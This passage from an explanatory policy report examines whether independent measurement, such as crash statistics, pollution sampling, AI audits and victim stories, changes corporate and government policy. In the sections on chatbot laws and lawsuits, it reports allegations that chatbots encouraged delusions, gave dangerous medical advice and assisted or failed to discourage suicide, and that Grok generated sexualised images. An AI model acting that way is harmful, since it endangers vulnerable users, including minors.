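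The reports provide only the number of crashes. To get a crash rate, researchers have to divide by miles driven, which the federal rule does not require companies to report. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily.

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Outsiders can check much of the crash count by matching Waymo's published crash list to federal reports, but the mileage is harder to check. Companies can also ask the federal agency that collects the reports to keep parts of them confidential, including the description of the crash.

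The human benchmark involves more judgement. Waymo's taxis operate mainly in certain cities, so the comparison has to use human drivers in the same places. The highway agency has also estimated that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and correcting for this raises the human rate by nearly half. If Waymo's 82% reduction includes this correction, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74%. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer by this measure.

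The result does not extend to deaths, which are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the human one. Waymo's published total was only about that large, so even a record with no deaths would have been barely informative. The Waymo analysis also covers only Waymo's cars and the roads they drove on, so it does not show that another company's cars are safe.

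### AI-written articles on the web

Individual readers can't tell how much of what everyone reads is machine-written, even though they can usually judge whether a single article is accurate. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-marketing firm Graphite tried to measure this share using 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It counted an article as AI-generated if a detector made by the company Surfer attributed more than half the text to AI. The share of AI-generated articles reached 39% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and passed 50% in November 2024, though its growth had levelled off by then.

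Graphite estimated the detector's error rates in two ways. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT existed, nearly all of which people must have written. It missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Anyone can use these rates to correct the result:

true share = (share flagged − 0.042) ÷ (1 − 0.042 − 0.006)

If the detector flags 50% of articles, the true share is about 48%, so the errors hardly matter. If it flags 5%, the true share is under 1%, because most of the flagged articles are false alarms. The detector would therefore be a poor way to measure AI use at a newspaper group that rarely uses it.

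The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. People may have started to write more like chatbots, which would increase false alarms, and the detector may miss text from other models or text an editor has reworked. Common Crawl is incomplete because some publishers block it.

Machine-written articles may make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is published. In a separate analysis, Graphite found that about 86% of the articles in Google's search results were human-written. Neither the share of published articles nor the share of search results measures whether readers were worse informed, because a machine-written recipe may be good and people published many false articles before 2022.

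### Making companies publish the numbers

The American employment study depends on payroll records that ADP chooses to share and could presumably stop sharing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish regular indicators from these records so that others can follow the trend. They suggest that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not could help to identify its effects. This comparison would require reliable records of which firms use AI and for what, and researchers would still have to allow for firms choosing whether to adopt it.

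In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The department would publish the results. Including unfilled positions is sensible, since the American and French evidence points to less hiring rather than more dismissals.

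The bill's weakness is that employers would have to judge the cause themselves. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies announcing mass layoffs to tick a box if technology or automation contributed, and in the first months none did. Some may have had nothing to declare, but companies also have little reason to invite bad publicity. Figures that require less interpretation, such as hires by age and occupation, would probably be more useful, because independent researchers could make the comparisons.

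A California law signed in October 2025 sets a narrower requirement for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. The law does not require companies to report how many users they have, so a rise in referrals could mean that the service had grown. It could also mean that the company had become better at recognising distress.

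European law instead gives approved researchers access to some platforms' internal data, and Kommerskollegium's 2026 proposals would make fuller use of such powers. Researchers with access can ask questions that legislators did not anticipate, but they must first apply and qualify. Published statistics are less detailed, but a journalist or a small charity can check them without permission.

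## Whether measurement changes policy

Whether companies publish the figures or outsiders collect them, they change policy only if someone acts on them. A company or government acted after most of the campaigns described so far, but a single case seldom shows what would have happened without the measurement. Comparing many campaigns can help by giving some idea of how often no action follows a measurement.

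### How often officials use volunteers' data

Researchers compiled an inventory of 503 European citizen science projects relevant to environmental policy, most of which monitored wildlife. They sent a questionnaire to 108 projects that had influenced policy or seemed likely to, and 45 replied. For nearly every stage of policymaking, more than 80% of these said their data could be useful. But only 58% of project leaders knew of officials using the data to define a problem, and 40% to 45% knew of officials using it to give early warning or carry out a policy. For some stages, up to 30% did not know whether their data had been used.

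These percentages are probably too high for citizen science as a whole, since the researchers picked promising projects and project leaders judged their own influence. The 58% comes to about 26 projects, which would be 5% of the inventory if officials had used data from none of the others. Older projects were more likely to have influenced policy, perhaps because officials prefer data they can count on receiving every year. Scientific credentials made no detectable difference to whether officials used the data at all, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

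In 2018 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that 27% of the agency's staff used citizen science for public engagement and 23% for research, but only 1% used it in regulatory decisions and 1% for enforcement.

American law gives volunteers' data more weight for water than for air. When a state lists its polluted waters, rules under the Clean Water Act require it to consider all readily available data, including the public's, and to explain in writing why it rejects any. Many states therefore help volunteer groups produce data that officials can use. The Clean Air Act has no equivalent requirement, and a federal appeals court has held that the EPA may ignore private readings it cannot verify. In Houston, a community group placed five monitors, costing about $4,000 each, in an area with only one official monitor. The group's monitors sometimes recorded pollution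 well above national standards. The EPA did not use the data to decide whether the city met those standards, partly because of the type of monitor and the length of the study.

Equipment explains some of this difference, since volunteers can test water with the same devices as the agencies but cannot afford approved air monitors. Some pollutants also have no limit to enforce. The Scholars Strategy Network gives the example of a medical sterilisation plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania, that emits ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. No federal rule limits its concentration in outdoor air, so even a very high reading would not show that the plant had broken such a rule.

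Kibugi (2026), in *Federal and State Leaders Turn Their Backs on Pollution Monitoring*, reports that residents are measuring pollution themselves as American governments do less of it. Residents can replace some of the lost data, but not a government agency's power to order a company to stop polluting.

### Fines and accidents at five plants

O'Rourke and Macey (2003), in *Community Environmental Policing*, examined what happened after residents began taking air samples with buckets near five refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana. In 2001 they carried out 25 interviews with residents, officials and company representatives. They also collected official records of penalties and of "episodes", such as fires, leaks and other accidental releases:

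| Plant | Buckets introduced | Penalties, year before | Penalties, year after | Episodes, year before | Episodes, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unocal (later Tosco), Rodeo | August 1995 | $27,513 | $82,047 | 25 | 47 |
| Chevron, Richmond | November 1996 | $28,825 | $34,180 | 31 | 18 |
| Shell Chemical, Norco | December 1998 | $330,000 | $73,458 | 25 | 51 |
| Motiva, Norco | June 1999 | $0 | $0 | 84 | 80 |
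| Orion, New Sarpy | July 1999 | $0 | $5,050 | 21 | 39 |

Penalties rose at three of the plants, but it is hard to credit the buckets with much of the increase. At Rodeo, residents were already suing Unocal over a 16-day chemical release in 1994, and the company settled for $80 million in 1997. Louisiana had penalised Shell Chemical two weeks before residents took their first sample in Norco. Motiva agreed to penalties of $1.5 million, but a whistleblower had played an important part in that investigation. The best evidence that the buckets had an effect comes from Orion, where state officials said that residents' complaints had prompted a comprehensive investigation.

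The number of episodes is an ambiguous measure, because a company under scrutiny may report more accidents. Orion had also reopened only three months before the sampling began, so more accidents were likely as production increased. Residents elsewhere may have started sampling after an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement was likely anyway. O'Rourke and Macey could not separate these effects because they had no comparison with similar plants without buckets. They did not claim that the buckets alone had increased enforcement.

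They found clearer effects on what people knew. Residents learned which chemicals the plants emitted, and companies and Californian agencies began taking more of their own measurements. No court had yet accepted a bucket sample as evidence.

### What follows an audit of an AI system

The best-known audit of an AI product is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the three companies whose products they tested. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

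| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The contrast suggests that naming a company makes it improve its product. The evidence is not conclusive, since Amazon and Kairos, the two unnamed companies, had no earlier result and may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs to expect the second time. But Amazon and Kairos did poorly on the same test, so it had not become easier. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that repeated audits of this kind remain rare, even though companies often change their systems without announcing it.

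Better accuracy did not settle whether the police should use facial recognition. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales to the police in June 2020, more than two years after the first audit and within weeks of George Floyd's murder by a police officer in Minneapolis. The audits had given critics an argument against the technology, but the protests over Floyd's death apparently determined when the companies acted.

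Most audits have much less visible results. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared 341 academic audit papers from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, charities, law firms, consultants and governments. They found that academic auditors seldom demanded a specific change, and that the effects of their audits were often unclear. Among papers that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in the abstract. Journalists' investigations had the most impact, followed by those of civil society groups, which often went to court.

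This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched systematically for academic papers but chose prominent examples from the other fields. For journalism, they examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most successful outlets. A fair comparison would include local newspapers' forgotten investigations. The review also doesn't report what percentage of audits led to change.

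Even a good test may achieve little. The recruitment company HireVue paid for an audit of its own software and set the audit's scope. It did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) relays Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to appear accountable. The problem may also affect audits that the law requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examines the yearly audits of large platforms required by the EU's Digital Services Act and finds that conventional methods may be structurally insufficient to hold the platforms accountable.

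Outside auditors have had more success when someone could force the organisation to respond, or when it chose to cooperate. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove helped bring a court challenge to an algorithm that sorted visa applications, and the government dropped the algorithm in 2020. According to *Access Denied* (2025), the government never released further information about how it had worked. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, gave auditors the data they needed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the auditors found indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and that this led to recourse for those affected.

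### A named child and a statistic

Campaigners often say that one victim's story persuades people more than a number does. The usual evidence is *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), in which Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Those who had read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.83, while those who had read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

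In another of the experiments, people who read Rokia's story together with the statistics gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 from those who read the story alone and $1.14 from those who read only the statistics. Adding a total to a victim's story might therefore weaken a campaign's appeal.

Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect or none. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016), a meta-analysis of 41 results, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. For *The Identifiable Victim Effect in Charitable Giving* (2014), Lesner and Rasmussen sent nearly 26,000 letters to a Danish charity's previous donors. A letter about one victim did not raise significantly more than a letter with statistics. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the original experiments with 1,004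 people and found no effect, though the donations were hypothetical.

People may pay little attention to the size of a number. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed 500 Americans pairs of decisions in which AI characters from different social groups had behaved differently, and asked which case more urgently needed a review. Across 8,010 choices, participants favoured cases that were relevant to many people or involved high stakes, and cases in which every character from one group did the same thing. The size of the gap between groups mattered less. This suggests that a campaign should explain what is at stake instead of relying on a large percentage.

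Neither kind of experiment tests political influence directly. Small and colleagues measured gifts of up to $5 from people acting alone, but passing a law depends less directly on the average person's support. A bereaved parent who persuades one determined legislator may achieve more than a story that slightly moves thousands of readers.

### Chatbot laws and lawsuits after individual deaths

Recent American action on chatbots has followed individual deaths closely. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in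 California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning appeared two weeks after Newsom signed the law, so it cannot have prompted the law.

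Independent tests existed by then, but they did not lead to the stronger restrictions some campaigners wanted. Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews technology for families, had tested companion chatbots in 2025 and judged them too dangerous for anyone under 18. It sponsored a second California bill, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed Padilla's, saying it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. The stronger bill would have cost companies more, so its failure does not show that the tests were useless.

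Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for younger users. A state can prove that a company misled customers about safety without first estimating how many people the product harmed.

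A death does not always lead to a law. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow's account made international news, but Belgium did not pass a law like California's. American families had lawyers, state legislators willing to act, and a growing number of similar cases.

### Eight campaigns compared

The table lists the best-documented campaigns from earlier sections. "Already under way" means that officials had acted or companies had made commitments before the first independent result.

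| Campaign | What it measured | Exposure or outcome | Who confirmed it | First official act | Already under way | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | Strontium-90 in baby teeth | Exposure | Laboratories in several European countries | Test ban treaty, August 1963 | Pause in testing from 1958, before any teeth arrived | Treaty ban on atmospheric tests |
| Norco | Solvent in the air | Exposure | Environmental agencies | Agencies took their own samples | State penalty against Shell two weeks earlier | Shell's purchase of nearby homes, agreed in 2002 |
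| Flint | Lead in tap water | Exposure | Children's blood tests pointed the same way | City's lead advisory, September 2015 | State officials were defending their own results | Return to Detroit's water |
| Comcast | Forged packets | Exposure | Associated Press and Max Planck Institute | Federal inquiry, January 2008 | Federal principles on open internet access, 2005 | Comcast's new traffic system; a court overturned the federal order |
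| Facebook | Recommendations of political groups | Exposure | Facebook blamed technical problems | Senator's demand for an explanation | Facebook's promise to stop | Recommendations continued five months later |
| Instacart | Different prices for the same groceries | Exposure | Instacart acknowledged price tests | Senate bill announced the same day | State bills on the use of personal data in pricing | End of the price tests |
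| FairFare | Uber's share of Colorado fares | Outcome | Researchers checked several records with test rides | Transparency law, June 2024 | A similar bill had failed in 2023 | Fare and pay shown after every trip |
| Grok | Sexualised images | Exposure; consent not measured | Three groups made separate counts | French investigation, 2 January 2026 | That investigation preceded the first count | Restrictions on X; EU ban on such AI systems |

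Seven of the eight campaigns measured only exposure, so policymakers do not always wait for proof of injury. In most cases, some official action or policy proposal preceded the result. Assuming that the campaigns caused the policy changes that followed would therefore give many of them too much credit, although measurement can still help by providing new evidence that a stalled proposal may need.

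### Publicity, allies or tragedy

These cases are consistent with at least three accounts of how policy changes. According to one, measurement creates pressure by itself, because it turns a suspicion into a fact that a company has to answer. Instacart is the best example, since it ended its price tests 13 days after the results appeared, although nobody had died and no law clearly forbade the tests. Comcast also announced a new system before regulators had ordered one.

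Some governments have acted as though they believed this account. After an environmental group tested Wyoming streams for pollution from grazing cattle, the state legislature created special penalties in 2015 for people who crossed private land to collect environmental data. The penalties applied even when the data came from public land, until a federal court struck down that part of the law. The livestock industry probably would not have wanted this protection if the measurements had no effect.

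Publicity seems to work best when a named company can stop the practice with little loss to its business. Instacart could switch off its tests and still deliver groceries. Facebook, in contrast, kept recommending political groups for months after The Markup showed that it had broken its promise to stop. Uber would lose much more from a cap on its share of fares, and Colorado drivers have so far won only disclosure.

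A second account is that measurement helps only when a campaign already has allies and a law or procedure through which they can act. The strongest evidence comes from the United States, where volunteers' water and air data are treated differently under different laws. Flint also fits this account, because residents could compare their results with a legal action level and worked with engineers and a paediatrician. In Colorado, a union was already preparing to reintroduce its bill when it received the drivers' data.

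This account is hard to test in hindsight, because almost any successful campaign turns out to have had an ally and some relevant law. A fair test requires specifying in advance which allies and laws matter. Instacart is a difficult case for the account, unless the possibility of a federal investigation counts as legal leverage. But nearly every large American company faces that vague threat, including those that ignore their critics.

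The third account is that individual tragedies cause policy to change and measurement comes later. It explains the timing of the chatbot laws and of the companies' retreat from police facial recognition better than the other two do. In Grok's case too, women and girls had complained publicly before anyone estimated the number of images. The total that researchers later published may have mattered mainly because people had already seen some of the pictures.

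A tragedy can also lead to measurement. California's law will produce annual figures on referrals to crisis services because of the campaign that followed Sewell Setzer's death. But many of the harms in this report will not cause a tragedy that prompts a campaign. With a 20-cent grocery surcharge, for example, a statistic may be the only evidence that anyone was affected.

Overall, the second account fits the laws best, and the first fits the withdrawn products. Deaths appear to most influence which problems legislators take up and when. These judgements rest on a few cases, and the accounts can all be true of the same campaign.

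### The failures that nobody writes up

The table is a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed, because successful ones are much more likely to leave a record. Suppose 100 groups measure a harm and a change follows in 20 cases. If somebody writes up 80% of those 20 but only 10% of the other 80, readers will find accounts of 16 successes and 8 failures. The success rate will appear to be 67%, when the true rate is 20%.

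Even the true rate at which policy changed after measurement would not show how often measurement caused the change. If policy changed in 20 of 100 cases but would have changed in 15 of them anyway, the measurements made a difference in only five. Founders and funders have reasons to claim credit for all 20, while an unsuccessful group may have run out of money before anyone could interview its members. The European inventory reduces this problem by starting from a list of projects, but it found them partly through their websites and relied on those willing to answer.

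A public register of measurement campaigns would help show whether measurement changes policy. Before collecting data, each campaign would record what it planned to measure, which change it wanted and who could make that change. Researchers could follow every registered campaign for several years, including those that never published a result. They could then compare the outcomes with what happened on similar problems that nobody had measured.

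An organisation that tests many companies could measure the effect of publicity by choosing at random which companies to name first. Suppose it finds hidden price differences at 40 online shops. It names 20, withholds the other names for three months, and then tests all 40 again without warning. If 12 of the named shops have stopped and only 3 of the others have, publicity probably caused most of the difference. The delay would leave some customers paying more for longer, and it would be unacceptable for a serious danger such as contaminated water. The unnamed shops might also change because they expect to be named next, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

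Researchers could test how much allies and legal duties matter by running the same measurement in states that require an agency to consider outside data and in states that do not. If agencies responded equally often in both groups, the legal duty would seem less important than the contrast between water and air suggests. The states would need to be similar in other ways, because a legislature that welcomes volunteers' evidence may also be more willing to act on it.

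To separate the effect of a tragedy from that of measurement, researchers could compare places that have had a publicised death, an independent measurement, both or neither. If bills appear equally often after a death whether or not anyone has measured the harm, measurement does little to prompt them. It might still influence what the bills require, so researchers would have to read the bills as well as count them. Chatbots would be a suitable subject because many American states are considering similar rules at the same time.
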